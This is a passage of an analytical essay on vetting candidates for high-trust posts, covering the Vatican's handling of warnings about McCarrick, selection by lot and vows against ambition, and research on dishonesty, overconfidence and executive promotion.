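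An unsigned letter is weak evidence because its author risks nothing by lying. But one writer said he withheld his name "for fear of reprisal", and the nuncio could have checked the claims about shared beds by asking the priests who lived in McCarrick's house.

In 1994 a priest and the head of an order of nuns warned the nuncio, Cacciavillan, about McCarrick's conduct with seminarians. Cacciavillan telephoned Cardinal James Hickey of Washington, an old friend of McCarrick's, who wrote a glowing defence of him. Hickey also advised having two priests interview the accuser under oath, but Cacciavillan did not pursue the matter.

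Three years later a psychiatrist, Richard Fitzgibbons, brought a signed letter to the Vatican department for bishops. He had evaluated a priest, known as Priest 1, who said that McCarrick had made sexual advances to him when the priest was a seminarian. Fitzgibbons believed Priest 1 and thought he would sign a statement. The investigators found no sign that anyone followed this up. That month the department passed over McCarrick for archbishop of Chicago, partly because it worried that promoting him in such a "flammable" environment would risk a scandal. It left him in charge of the seminarians in Newark.

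### O'Connor's letter and the four bishops

In October 1999 O'Connor, who was seriously ill, wrote a six-page letter to the new nuncio, Gabriel Montalvo. He described McCarrick as a friend of extraordinary ability but advised "very strongly against" promoting him. He reported the shared beds and the allegations of abuse, enclosed four of the anonymous letters, and named three people Montalvo could consult: a bishop, a lawyer and a priest-psychologist who had spoken to Priest 1. He weakened his warning by saying that the behaviour had reportedly stopped and that he was not certain of the charges.

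The pope asked for the opinion of Cacciavillan, who was by then back in Rome. Cacciavillan replied that no victim had publicly accused McCarrick and that a papal visit to Newark in 1995 had gone well. He opposed questioning the people O'Connor had named, because this could create a "trial situation". The pope then had Montalvo check "without urgency" whether the accusations were unfounded.

In May 2000 Montalvo asked four bishops who had served in New Jersey for any facts they had about McCarrick's morals. He wrote to at least three of them and told them to return his letter without keeping a copy.

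| Bishop | What he knew, according to the investigators | What he told the nuncio |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Hughes | Three priests had told him of McCarrick's sexual conduct with them | He had no "direct, factual information", and he mentioned only two accusers, both guilty of misconduct with minors |
| James McHugh | He had seen McCarrick grope a young cleric at a dinner in 1990 | He had never witnessed "any improper behavior", though the overnight guests were imprudent |
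| John Smith | He had been at the same dinner and understood what was happening | An accusation would leave him "completely shocked", and malicious priests might be spreading stories |
| Vincent Breen | He had heard rumours | He repeated the rumours and suggested asking Hughes |

The Holy See concluded that three of the four had given inaccurate and incomplete information. The evidence about the dinner comes from only one witness, Dominic Bottino, a priest who had driven McHugh there and first told his superiors in 2018. The evidence against Hughes is stronger, because another priest remembered how relieved Priest 4 had been after meeting Hughes, and Hughes's diocese held a treatment centre's written account of what Priest 1 had alleged.

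Montalvo judged Hughes and McHugh the most reliable of the four because they seemed impartial and consistent. There is no record that he asked any of them a follow-up question. He did not contact the lawyer or the psychologist, since he thought this would violate McCarrick's right to confidentiality, but he later offered to do so. Several men also called the nuncio's office anonymously to warn against promoting McCarrick. A priest there asked two of them for more details or a signed statement. Both refused, and Montalvo decided he could do nothing more.

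Even so, Montalvo advised against promotion, as Hughes had. In July the pope decided not to send McCarrick to Washington. Montalvo had found enough reason for caution to stop the promotion, but he had not established the facts, so the decision was easy to reverse.

### The pope's change of mind

On 6 August 2000 McCarrick wrote to the pope's private secretary to rebut O'Connor's allegations. "I have never had sexual relations with any person," he said, and he denied ever abusing anyone. O'Connor had marked his own letter for the nuncio's eyes only, so someone had evidently told McCarrick about it. The pope read McCarrick's letter, seems to have changed his mind within weeks, and appointed him in November.

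The investigators could only infer John Paul II's reasons. He had known McCarrick since the 1970s and valued his work, especially in the former communist countries of Europe. In Poland he had seen people use false accusations to discredit bishops, which probably made him more willing to believe the denial. Officials considered Priest 1 unreliable because he had abused two teenage boys. The Vatican had also never received a complaint directly from a victim.

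Some of these reasons deserved weight, since a former seminarian had accused Cardinal Joseph Bernardin of Chicago of abuse in 1993 and withdrawn the charge the next year. But Priest 1's crimes did not show that he was lying about McCarrick, and the lack of direct complaints meant little when officials had not tried to speak to the accusers they knew about. McCarrick's usefulness was not evidence of innocence. The investigators concluded that his fundraising skills had counted heavily but had not been decisive, and they found no evidence that his gifts to the Church had influenced important decisions.

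In late 2005, after new details of Priest 1's allegations reached Rome, officials under Benedict XVI asked McCarrick to step down as archbishop. They later told him to keep a lower profile but opened no trial, and he kept travelling and ministering in public. In 2017 the New York archdiocese received an accusation that he had abused a minor in the early 1970s. Francis had him resign as a cardinal. In 2019, 30 years after Priest 4 had gone to Hughes, the Vatican found McCarrick guilty of abusing minors and seminarians and expelled him from the priesthood. Catholic News Agency's *A timeline of abuse allegations against deceased former cardinal Theodore McCarrick* (2025) appeared shortly after his death.

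### Why the references were worth so little

The three bishops all had reasons to keep quiet. McCarrick had consecrated McHugh and Smith as bishops, and both had lived in his residence. If Hughes had told Montalvo about Priest 4, he would have had to explain why he had done nothing for 11 years. Hughes had also advised another accuser, the Brazilian priest Lauro Sedlmayer, to forgive McCarrick "for the good of the Church". No one can be sure of the bishops' motives, but Montalvo could have seen at the time that McHugh and Smith owed much to McCarrick.

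The seminarians had less reason to protect McCarrick, but he had power over their careers. After fleeing McCarrick's bed, Priest 4 thought, "I am finished in the diocese." People close to McCarrick knew more about him than any file contained, just as the sailors at Bangor knew things about their crewmates that they kept quiet. Montalvo asked only bishops about McCarrick, whereas the US Army's assessment programme surveyed candidates' subordinates.

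The value of a clean reference depends heavily on how often informants report the misconduct they know about. Suppose that 10% of candidates have committed serious misconduct, and that the one informant the nuncio asks always knows about it. If informants report it 90% of the time, a clean reference reduces the chance of misconduct from 10% to about 1%. If they report it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, so the reference is almost useless. Asking 20 such informants adds little if they all depend on the candidate or all fear a scandal.

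Praise from people who don't know about the misconduct is even less useful. Four senior churchmen warmly recommended McCarrick for Washington in the summer of 2000, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them had heard the rumours.

In its summary, reprinted in National Catholic Register's *The McCarrick Report*, the Vatican partly blames informants who "did not always disclose all they knew". That is true, but officials in Washington and Rome also knew whom to ask and did not ask.

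### New rules for reporting bishops

In *Vos Estis Lux Mundi*, Francis (2023) made permanent the rules he had introduced on a trial basis in 2019. Priests and members of religious orders must promptly report sexual abuse and any attempt by a bishop to obstruct an investigation of it. No one may retaliate against them for reporting or order an accuser to keep silent. The duty to report also covers the molestation of adult seminarians, according to Omnes, a Catholic magazine. Had these rules been in force, Hughes would therefore have had to report what Priest 4 and Sedlmayer told him.

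The rules exempt anything a priest learns in confession or similar spiritual guidance. Sedlmayer first described McCarrick's conduct in confession, and Bottino first spoke of the dinner to his spiritual adviser. A duty to report is also hard to enforce against someone like Hughes, who heard the complaints in private.

Reports about a bishop go to Rome and to the archbishop of his province, who normally investigates under Rome's instructions. If the archbishop himself is accused, the report goes to Rome and to the senior bishop under him. In McCarrick's province, the bishops under him included Hughes, McHugh and Smith at various times.

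The 2023 revision extended the rules to lay leaders of international Catholic associations, according to Vatican News' *Pope confirms ‘Vos estis lux mundi’ procedures against abuse* (2023). Lay people may help investigate a bishop, but the archbishop decides whether to use them. Under the rules, it is "very useful" but not mandatory for bishops to keep lists of qualified helpers.

Survivors' groups and some canon lawyers object that bishops still investigate bishops and that the Church does not have to publish the results. Priest 4 told the Vatican's investigators that Church leaders should look for victims instead of waiting for them to come forward. The rules partly answer the first objection, because an investigator with a conflict of interest must withdraw and Rome can appoint someone else. They also protect the accused person's good name, which is a reason for discretion during an investigation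 but a poor reason for keeping a finding of guilt secret. Supervision from Rome can correct local favouritism, but in 2000 Rome itself overrode the local warnings.

These rules deal with accusations and don't change how candidates are vetted. In the Synod of Bishops' *The Procedures for the Selection of Candidates for the Episcopate*, completed after June 2025, a study group proposed changes to that vetting. Each diocese awaiting a bishop would have a committee that included two elected lay people, and the nuncio would consult about as many lay people and members of religious orders as clergy. He would avoid leading questions, interview some informants in person and keep a written record. Church officials would also review the selection process regularly.

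With wider consultation, the nuncio would be more likely to hear from someone who owed the candidate nothing. But the group kept the duty of secrecy and did not list seminarians among those he should consult. It also did not propose that anyone independent of the nuncio check an accusation before the pope decides. The proposals are not yet law, and the group acknowledged that the Church would have to amend canon law to put them into effect.

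## Choosing leaders who do not seek the post

Some institutions try to keep out people who press for a post, or arrange the choice so that pressing does them little good. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who argued in the *Republic* that a city is governed best when its rulers are the people least eager to rule. Candidates do sometimes plead their own case, and Theodore McCarrick became archbishop of Washington only after writing to the pope's secretary in his own defence.

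The argument for choosing leaders who do not seek the post is that dishonest people have more to gain from holding it. An honest holder gets the salary, the honour and the satisfaction of the work. A dishonest one gets all that plus whatever they can steal or extort, and so has more reason to campaign. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible candidates are dishonest, and that 8 of those 10 volunteer but only 18 of the 90 honest ones do. Nearly a third of the 26 volunteers are then dishonest, compared with about 3% of the 74 who do not volunteer.

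Barring the volunteers would also exclude 18 honest people, some of whom probably want the job because they would be good at it. Unwilling leaders may lack drive or skill. Celestine V was an elderly hermit when the cardinals elected him pope in 1294. He let the king of Naples steer many of his appointments and resigned after about five months.

Ambitious people can also learn to hide their ambition. If the eight dishonest volunteers keep quiet and the honest ones don't, banning volunteers removes only honest people, and the dishonest share of the remaining candidates rises to 12%.

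### The Jesuit vow against ambition

The constitutions of the Jesuits, a Catholic order, call ambition "the mother of all evils in any community or congregation". Professed members, who have taken the order's full vows, promise God never to seek high office within it, even indirectly, and to expose anyone they see doing so.

The order's constitutions give its head, the superior general, a life term. Delegates from around the world elect him after about four days of one-to-one conversations. They may ask one another about a man's strengths and failings, but nobody may campaign. An appointed adviser, the admonitor, may later tell the general privately that he is doing something wrong.

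In these conversations a delegate can ask ten people about the same man and follow up on their answers, which the nuncio in the McCarrick case apparently did not do. The delegates' errors are also likely to be more independent than if they had all heard the same speeches. But if the man never hears what others say about him, he cannot correct false accusations.

The duty to expose ambition is harder to assess. Sailors at Bangor and bishops in New Jersey kept quiet about colleagues' misconduct, and Jesuits may be just as reluctant to report a friend. But a rival gains by reporting, so the rule could help an ambitious man who accuses others first. The rule probably works best against open campaigning, which many people can see. The admonitor's weakness is that he can criticise the general but cannot overrule him.

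### Lots in Cairo, Basel and Venice

The Coptic Orthodox Church, Egypt's largest Christian church, chooses its pope by drawing lots among the three candidates who receive the most votes from clergy and lay electors. In November 2012 a blindfolded boy drew the name of Bishop Tawadros, who had come second in the vote. Believers regard the result as God's choice, which may make it easier for the losers to accept.

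The draw also reduces the rewards of campaigning. A candidate who is sure of a place in the top three gains nothing from extra votes, and a faction with one finalist has only a one-in-three chance of winning. But an unfit finalist has the same chance, even if hardly anyone would have put him first. A faction that fills all three places is certain to win, so the result depends heavily on how the church draws up the shortlist.

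The University of Basel adopted a similar method in 1718 because powerful families were interfering in professors' appointments, according to *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020). Candidates first had to prove their qualifications. If two or three were eligible, the university chose one by lot. If more than three were eligible, the professors were divided by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret ballot, and the winner was drawn by lot from the nominees.

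Venice elected its head of state, the doge, but used lots to choose the voters. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the procedure began with a draw of 30 members from the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles, and a second draw reduced them to nine.

| Round | Drawn by lot | Number they elected | Votes each person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of the first 30 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
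| 2 | 12 of the 40 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 3 | 9 of the 25 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | 11 of the 45 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 5 | No draw | The doge | 25 of 41 |

A faction with 60% of the council's seats has about a 23% chance of getting at least seven of the first nine places. Otherwise, it cannot name anyone in that round without outside votes. Bribery is also difficult, because nobody knows early on whose vote will matter. Even a bribed member of the 45 has only a 24% chance of remaining after the next draw.

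The computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann analysed the procedure in 2007. They found that it made popular candidates more likely to win, gave minorities some opportunity and offered some resistance to corruption. A simpler procedure would have had very similar properties.

Berger and colleagues cite a comparison with Genoa, which introduced lots much later than Venice and suffered many civil wars between its clans, while Venice stayed stable for centuries. Two cities are too few to show that lots caused the difference, particularly as Venice also strictly limited the doge's powers.

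### Experiments with leaders chosen by lot

Berger and colleagues tested whether winning a contest encourages overconfident people to abuse power. They put 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six, and everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, the leader was drawn by lot from all six members, and in the rest, from the three best scorers, as at Basel.

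Each leader then chose one of four ways to divide money with the other five group members. The fairest gave everyone 210 units, worth about $23. The most selfish gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each, so compared with the fairest option, the leader gained 160 units and the others lost 1,000 in total. Leaders counted as overconfident if they thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had. In the table, "selfish" means either of the two greediest options.

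| | Top scorer | Lot among the top three | Lot among all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average score out of 30 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Overconfident leaders who chose selfishly | 11 of 28 | 3 of 25 | 6 of 17 |
| Other leaders who chose selfishly | 4 of 20 | 10 of 23 | 8 of 31 |
| All leaders who chose selfishly | 15 of 48 | 13 of 48 | 14 of 48 |

Among overconfident leaders, 39% of the contest winners chose selfishly, compared with 12% of those picked by lot from the top three. If the two methods made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. When the researchers described the contest to a new group of students, only 7% thought a selfish split would be appropriate, so the contest winners were not just following a shared belief that winners deserve more.

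The other leaders showed the opposite pattern, and across all leaders the three methods hardly differed. Berger and colleagues left this pattern to future research, because their theory concerned only overconfident people. Perhaps leaders who doubted their own ability treated a lucky appointment as a windfall. For an organisation that could not tell which candidates were overconfident, choosing leaders by lot would hardly have improved their conduct, and the leaders would have known less.

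Choosing leaders by lot looks more promising if nearly all the candidates are overconfident, as may be true of people who compete for the top job in a company. Berger and colleagues cite related research, which found chief executives more narcissistic than students. In their mathematical model, a well-designed mixture of contest and lot always beats a contest alone. But they assume that any element of chance completely removes the temptation that winning creates, and the experiment supports this only for overconfident leaders.

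Earlier experiments by the psychologist S. Alexander Haslam and colleagues measured how well groups performed. *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998) reports that groups with randomly chosen leaders did better at a survival task, in which a group typically has to agree which items would be most useful after a disaster, than groups whose members had selected a leader systematically. A second experiment repeated the result, and groups with a random leader also did better than groups with none. The researchers suggested that selected leaders may assert their superiority and so weaken the group's sense of common purpose.

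According to Roberto's *How You Select the Leader Matters* (2011), one of the systematic methods relied on members' ratings of themselves, so it favoured people who thought highly of their own leadership rather than people with proven skill. That makes the result relevant to the case against self-promoters, but it says little about a method such as Perisher, in which an expert watches candidates do the work. A survival task also rewards groups that pool what their members know. A submarine captain with 30 seconds to order a dive needs skills that such a task does not test.

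At Basel, only qualified candidates entered the draw. In *Mit Losglück zum Manager*, Rost, Osterloh and colleagues (2021) reject many people's objection that drawing lots would select incompetent people. Swiss voters nevertheless turned down a proposal to choose federal judges by lot, a result Osterloh and Frey (2022) regret in *Wie wichtig sind Manager für den Firmenerfolg*.

### Who wants to work for the state

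Lots and vows affect the choice among people who are already available. Researchers in India and Denmark studied the earlier question of who wants a public post, and they reached opposite results.

Hanna and Wang (2017) found in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* that students in India who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want government jobs. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach less than about 1% of the time. Students who reported above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. This difference is only weakly significant, but a second analysis using the students' exact totals gave stronger evidence.

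Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the reward, and compared the results with surprise attendance checks over about two years. Nurses with above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been at work. The task thus had some power to predict conduct outside the laboratory, which is unusual for a test of honesty. Direct questions about bribery did not predict absence, so an employer who simply asks candidates about their ethics may learn very little.

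In Denmark, by contrast, honest students were the ones drawn to public service, according to Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*. The 862 students, all at the University of Copenhagen, studied law, economics or political science. Each guessed 40 rolls of a die but reported the guess only after seeing the roll. An honest person would be right about 6.7 times, and the researchers estimated the share of rolls on which someone cheated as

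cheat rate = 6/5 × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6).

Someone who reports 20 correct guesses therefore has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the other students.

Part of this gap reflects differences in field of study. Adjusting for them shrinks the gap from about 10 points to 4.5 in an earlier version of the work, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service in Denmark* (2015). Economics students cheated far more than the others.

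The countries differed in which students wanted to work for the state, but Danish students were not more honest overall. More than half of them had totals so high that only 1% of honest people would reach them, compared with about a third of students in India, although the tasks differed.

Hanna and Wang's model helps to explain how this can happen. A person applies for a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A),

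where k is the government wage and f(A) is what someone of ability A could earn privately. The term g(P, C) is the extra benefit of the government job, which rises both with public spirit, P, and with willingness to cheat, C. Wanting the job can therefore be a sign of either trait. Where officials can easily take bribes or skip work, C counts for more. Where they can't, and the pay is low, public spirit has to supply most of the attraction.

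Starting pay for Danish graduates in these fields is about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month lower in the public sector than in private firms. Barfort and colleagues found that students who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service. The reverse was true of students who gave more to charity. These two measures accounted for about 30% of the honesty gap. Of the more dishonest half of the students, 19% ranked finance first, compared with 9% of the rest.

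The researchers then asked students to choose between public and private jobs at various wages. As public pay rose, the students who chose public jobs became less honest on average. Once public jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more than private ones, the gap reversed, and students who chose public jobs cheated more than those who chose private ones.

This is not a reason for governments to pay officials badly. A good salary gives an official more to lose if caught taking a bribe, and low pay may attract only applicants to a corrupt service who expect to supplement it with bribes. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) cautions that pay cuts may not help in poorer, more corrupt countries.

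A post's reputation may matter as much as its pay. If people believe that officials get rich, cheats have a reason to apply and honest people may stay away, which confirms the belief. Barfort and colleagues could not test this because they did not vary how corrupt the jobs seemed. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which cheating increased when participants could choose whether to be in a position to cheat. A post known for close checks may therefore deter some dishonest applicants before screening begins.

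The evidence on who wants a public post comes from students who had not yet started their careers, and only 29% of the Danish students invited took part. Of those who did, 155 had started work by the end of 2017. Their earlier preferences predicted the jobs they took, and the honesty gap was about the same size, though not statistically significant in such a small group. Candidates for high-trust posts have usually spent decades in an organisation that promotes some kinds of people and loses others, and neither study followed anyone that far.

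## How companies promote executives to chief executive

Most chief executives of large companies were promoted many times before getting the job. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, estimate that 2% of employees at larger American firms reach senior management and 0.002% of the country's labour force run a listed company. In one sample of these chief executives, the average person had worked for 21 years at four firms before being appointed. The board of directors makes the final choice and seldom needs a regulator's approval, except in banking.

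### General Electric's contest

The best-known contest to become chief executive took place at General Electric (GE), which made jet engines, turbines and medical scanners and owned a large finance business. Jack Welch, its chief executive since 1981, began looking for his successor in 1994 with a list of about two dozen candidates. Kraemer and Cianciolo (2017), in *Why Jeff Immelt’s GE Succession Will Go Much Better Than Jack Welch’s*, describe a search that lasted more than six years, much of it in public, and ended as a "horse-race" between three men. Jeff Immelt ran GE's medical business, Robert Nardelli its power business and James McNerney its aircraft engine business.

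Each finalist ran a business with thousands of employees and its own accounts, so the directors had far more evidence than an Army board gets from a file. But the three businesses sold different things in different markets. American utilities were buying gas turbines at a record pace in the late 1990s, which would have improved the results of whoever ran the power business.

GE also tried to stop the men from campaigning. Bill Conaty, its head of personnel, told Workforce, a trade magazine, that "running for office" ruined a contender's chances there. This resembles the Jesuit rule against ambition, but GE discouraged only open canvassing, so a contender could still campaign by producing impressive results.

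On 27 November 2000 GE chose Immelt, who at 44 was the youngest contender and a heavy favourite (CNNfn, *Immelt, the man for GE*, 2000). Welch called him "a natural leader" and praised his strategic intellect and team-building (CBS News). Eight days later Home Depot hired Nardelli and the manufacturer 3M hired McNerney (Isidore, *From GE to Home Depot*, 2000). GE had expected to lose them and had already placed possible successors in the three men's businesses.

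Immelt's record now looks poor. GE's market value was about $500 billion around the time he was chosen, according to Time's *GE's Talent Agency*, and roughly half that when he announced his departure in June 2017. Within 15 months after he stepped down as chief executive, GE revealed a $15 billion shortfall in its insurance reserves and wrote off about $22 billion, mostly on power businesses, including one he had bought in 2015. Fox Business's *GE CEO feud* cites people who knew Welch as saying he privately considered the appointment one of his biggest mistakes.

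Welch had a motive to blame his successor. Immelt took over days before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He inherited, as any other winner would have, the insurance business, a very high share price and a finance arm that needed government support in 2008.

The later careers of Nardelli and McNerney, who lost to Immelt, don't settle whether GE chose the wrong man. Nardelli left Home Depot in 2007 after shareholders protested about his pay. McNerney ran Boeing when it launched the 737 MAX in 2011, and two of these aircraft crashed after he had left, killing 346 people. A smooth handover also doesn't show that a board has chosen well. Kraemer and Cianciolo called the handover from Immelt to John Flannery a textbook case, but GE's board removed Flannery after 14 months.

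### Why overconfident managers win

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published the standard economic theory of promotion tournaments in 1981. They wanted to explain pay, in particular why a company might give its chief executive far more than the next person down. DeVaro and Fung (2024), in *The Importance of Luck in Executive Promotion Tournaments*, write each contestant's performance as

performance = ability + effort + luck.

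The company promotes the best performer, and the prize is the gap between the winner's pay, W₁, and the loser's pay, W₂. With two equally able contestants, each works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0),

where g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave the two almost level, so that a little more effort decides the contest. If luck follows a bell curve and its spread doubles, g(0) halves, and the company must double the pay gap to get the same effort. A huge salary for the chief executive may therefore be intended mainly to motivate the people one level below.

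In a rival theory, the pay gap arises because other companies treat a promotion as a sign of talent and bid for the winner, so the employer has to raise the winner's pay. When luck plays a larger part, promotion is a weaker sign of talent and the gap shrinks. DeVaro and Fung found that pay in nearly 85% of firms fitted this theory. The smallest 13% and the largest 2.5% fitted Lazear and Rosen's better, perhaps because rivals seldom poach executives from either group. GE lost both runners-up in just over a week, although it was easily large enough to be in the top group.

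Contestants can also make luck matter more, for instance by entering a new market. In DeVaro and Fung's model, they do so deliberately, even though they all judge the risks correctly.

In a 2008 model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, several managers who have each run a project compete to become chief executive. Some are overconfident, meaning that they underestimate how risky their projects are, and so they take on riskier ones. The board can see what each project earned, but not how able the manager is, how risky the project was or who is overconfident.

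Able managers get better results on average, so a board that wants the ablest chief executive should promote the manager with the best result. But risky projects produce more of the very best results, as well as more of the very worst. An overconfident manager, who takes more risks, therefore has a better chance of promotion than an equally able rational one. This happens even though the directors have no preference for bold people and draw the best conclusion they can from the results they see.

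Suppose that a board promotes whichever of three equally able managers produces the best result, and that one of them is overconfident and has results that vary twice as widely as the others'. This manager has a 40% chance of producing the best result, compared with 30% for each rival. The chance of producing the worst is also 40%, but finishing last is no worse for a manager than finishing second. With nine rational rivals instead of two, the overconfident manager wins about 24% of the time, nearly three times as often as any one rival, so the bias grows with the number of candidates.

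This effect can appear after only one round of promotion. If companies use similar contests at every level, it accumulates, as it did in the three-round tournament that gamblers came to dominate. Guenzel and Malmendier suggest that biased managers may therefore be more common near the top of a company than at the bottom.

### When overconfidence helps a company

Goel and Thakor also concluded that some overconfidence in a chief executive benefits shareholders. Chief executives usually have much of their wealth and their whole reputation tied to one company, so they tend to refuse risky projects that would be worthwhile on average. Shareholders who own stock in many companies would prefer them to accept these projects, and an executive who trusts good news slightly too much is more likely to do so.

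Suppose that a type of project loses $40 million on average, and that an internal forecast for a new one shows a profit of $100 million. A sensible estimate lies between the two figures, and a more reliable forecast should get more weight. In the table, the correct weight is 40% for the first forecast and 20% for the second. One executive uses the correct weight, the moderately overconfident one adds 10 percentage points to it, and the extremely overconfident one adds 40. All three are cautious and require an expected profit of at least $20 million.

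| | True average result | Unbiased executive expects | Moderately overconfident executive expects | Extremely overconfident executive expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable forecast | $16m profit | $16m, refuses | $30m, accepts | $72m, accepts |
| Unreliable forecast | $12m loss | $12m loss, refuses | $2m, refuses | $44m, accepts |

In Goel and Thakor's model, moderately overconfident executives do best for shareholders because they take good projects and refuse bad ones, while extremely overconfident executives take both. Overconfident chief executives in the model also spend too little on gathering information, because they think they already know enough. The board dismisses chief executives who are much too confident or much too timid.

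All of this measures success by the value of the company. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, and gains on other investments may offset that loss. People living beside a chemical plant have no such protection, so a chief executive's overconfidence may put them at too much risk even at a level that suits shareholders.

### Promoting the best salesperson

Testing these theories requires data on both the people a company promotes and those it passes over. The best such data cover jobs well below chief executive. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) examines 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager. The Peter Principle, from a satirical book of 1969, holds that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do. The paper tests a milder version, in which firms promote people who do well in their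 present job over those who would make the best managers.

A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month, according to Naked Capitalism's *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019). But among those promoted, the improvement in subordinates' sales was 7.5% smaller under managers who had sold twice as much before promotion.

That decline alone does not prove that firms chose badly. A weak seller is promoted only for some other strength, so the weak sellers who become managers are an unusually promising group. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many workers that month. Among these people too, the stronger sellers made worse managers. The researchers estimated that choosing purely for managerial promise would have raised the quality of managers by 30%.

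Firms may knowingly accept worse managers when they promote people for their sales, because ambitious workers would have less reason to sell if sales did not count towards promotion. Firms gave sales less weight where managers led large teams, which suggests that they understood the danger. They made little consistent use of a better sign of who would manage well, which was how often a worker had shared sales with colleagues. But once workers learned that sharing led to promotion, they could start sharing credit just to get promoted, much as missile officers cheated when exam scores began to decide careers.

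### What boards look for at the top

Researchers studying promotion to chief executive have to infer overconfidence from how executives handle their stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives' salaries already depend on the company, so a prudent executive cashes in options once they are worth a good deal. An executive who keeps them presumably expects the share price to keep rising.

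*Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) applied this measure to about 1,900 internal appointments between 1994 and 2011. Each post had roughly four candidates, so a typical candidate had a 25% chance. A candidate whose confidence was one standard deviation higher, a substantial but not extreme difference, had a chance of nearly 30%. At very high levels, further confidence may have reduced the chance.

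Holding on to stock options is an imperfect measure of overconfidence. Executives might keep their options because they know something good about the company, although earlier research found that overconfident chief executives tended to lose money by doing so. An executive who expects to win the top job also has a reason not to be seen selling, so the prospect of promotion could explain the apparent confidence.

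On average, companies that promoted confident executives performed no better or worse afterwards. Large, low-risk companies that did so gained value, as one would expect if their previous leaders had been too cautious. Boards whose directors were overcommitted or hard to replace also favoured confident executives, but their companies did not gain significantly. bobmorris.biz's *What Sets Successful CEOs Apart*, which draws on a database of executive assessments, reports a larger effect on promotion. High confidence more than doubled a candidate's chance of becoming chief executive but brought no advantage in performance.

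The firm ghSMART interviews candidates for about four hours each and grades them on some 30 characteristics. Kaplan and Sorensen (2017), in *Are CEOs Different?*, analysed more than 2,600 of its assessments, mostly for companies owned by investment funds. They found that candidates differed mainly in general ability, and secondly in whether their strengths were interpersonal (listening, working in teams and accepting criticism) or in execution (acting fast, pushing hard and holding others to account).

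Candidates for chief executive whose general ability was one standard deviation higher were 24.8% more likely to get the job. The same increase in interpersonal skills, relative to execution, raised the likelihood by 17.9%. But in earlier work on 316 candidates, Kaplan and colleagues had found that execution predicted success better than interpersonal skills did. Kaplan and Sorensen concluded that boards give interpersonal skills too much weight. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) extended the data to 4,939 candidates and again found that the chief executives companies hired had better interpersonal skills than the candidates they rejected.

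A board filling a high-trust post might reasonably keep favoring these skills, even though doing so is supposedly a mistake. The skills include openness to criticism, and a chief executive who cannot accept criticism is unlikely to hear about a danger in time. A company's owners may still count a ruthless executive as a success if the business grows before they sell it.

In the same data, integrity had the weakest link with general ability of all 30 characteristics. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 8% of the variation in integrity grades, compared with 55% of the variation in grades for being proactive. Directors who are impressed by a candidate overall have therefore learned very little about that candidate's integrity. The link may be weak partly because interviewers find integrity harder to judge.

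### How exceptional chief executives are

Boards often justify their choice of chief executive, and the pay, by saying that the talent required is rare. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, tested this using the Swedish army's assessments of 1.3 million men at the age of 18, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. Each conscript took a cognitive test and had an interview with a psychologist, who graded traits such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

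The interview grade predicted which men would become chief executives better than the cognitive test did. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% when the researchers combined both scores with height. For each large-company chief executive, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of these three traits than the median chief executive but did not reach such a post during the seven years studied. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

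The assessments did not cover everything that matters in business, and a man may change a lot after 18. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a company has only one person capable of leading it. If many people could do the job, a board can reject a brilliant candidate over a serious doubt about character and still find a capable chief executive. It could even draw lots among the finalists without losing much ability.

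### What happens to the losers

A company also loses some of the executives it passes over. Eric Chan and two colleagues examined 1,575 successions involving 6,393 executives at large American companies from 2002 to 2016. According to a news release from UT Austin, where Chan teaches, 34% of the losers left within a year. Each contest had about three losers, so this amounts to about one departure per contest. Many of those who left went on to lead elsewhere, as Nardelli and McNerney did.

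Executives who lost the contest for chief executive missed an average pay rise of 190%, or about $3 million, and those who stayed waited five years on average for another chance. The most able losers had good reason to leave, since those who moved got raises averaging 33%, compared with 5.8% for those who stayed. Some would have left anyway, and some new chief executives probably pushed their former rivals out.

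Able executives were 30% less likely to leave within a year when the company had named an heir in advance. But if a board names an heir early, the other candidates may stop trying, and the board loses the chance to compare them. An open contest, however, can leave a board with no obvious replacement if the winner turns out to be a bad choice. By the time GE's directors might have doubted Immelt, the other two finalists had long been running other companies.

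### Dark traits

Ruthlessness and charm might also help people win such contests. Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism "dark traits". Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with manipulation and, often, boldness. It varies by degree, and most people with somewhat raised scores have no disorder and commit no crimes.

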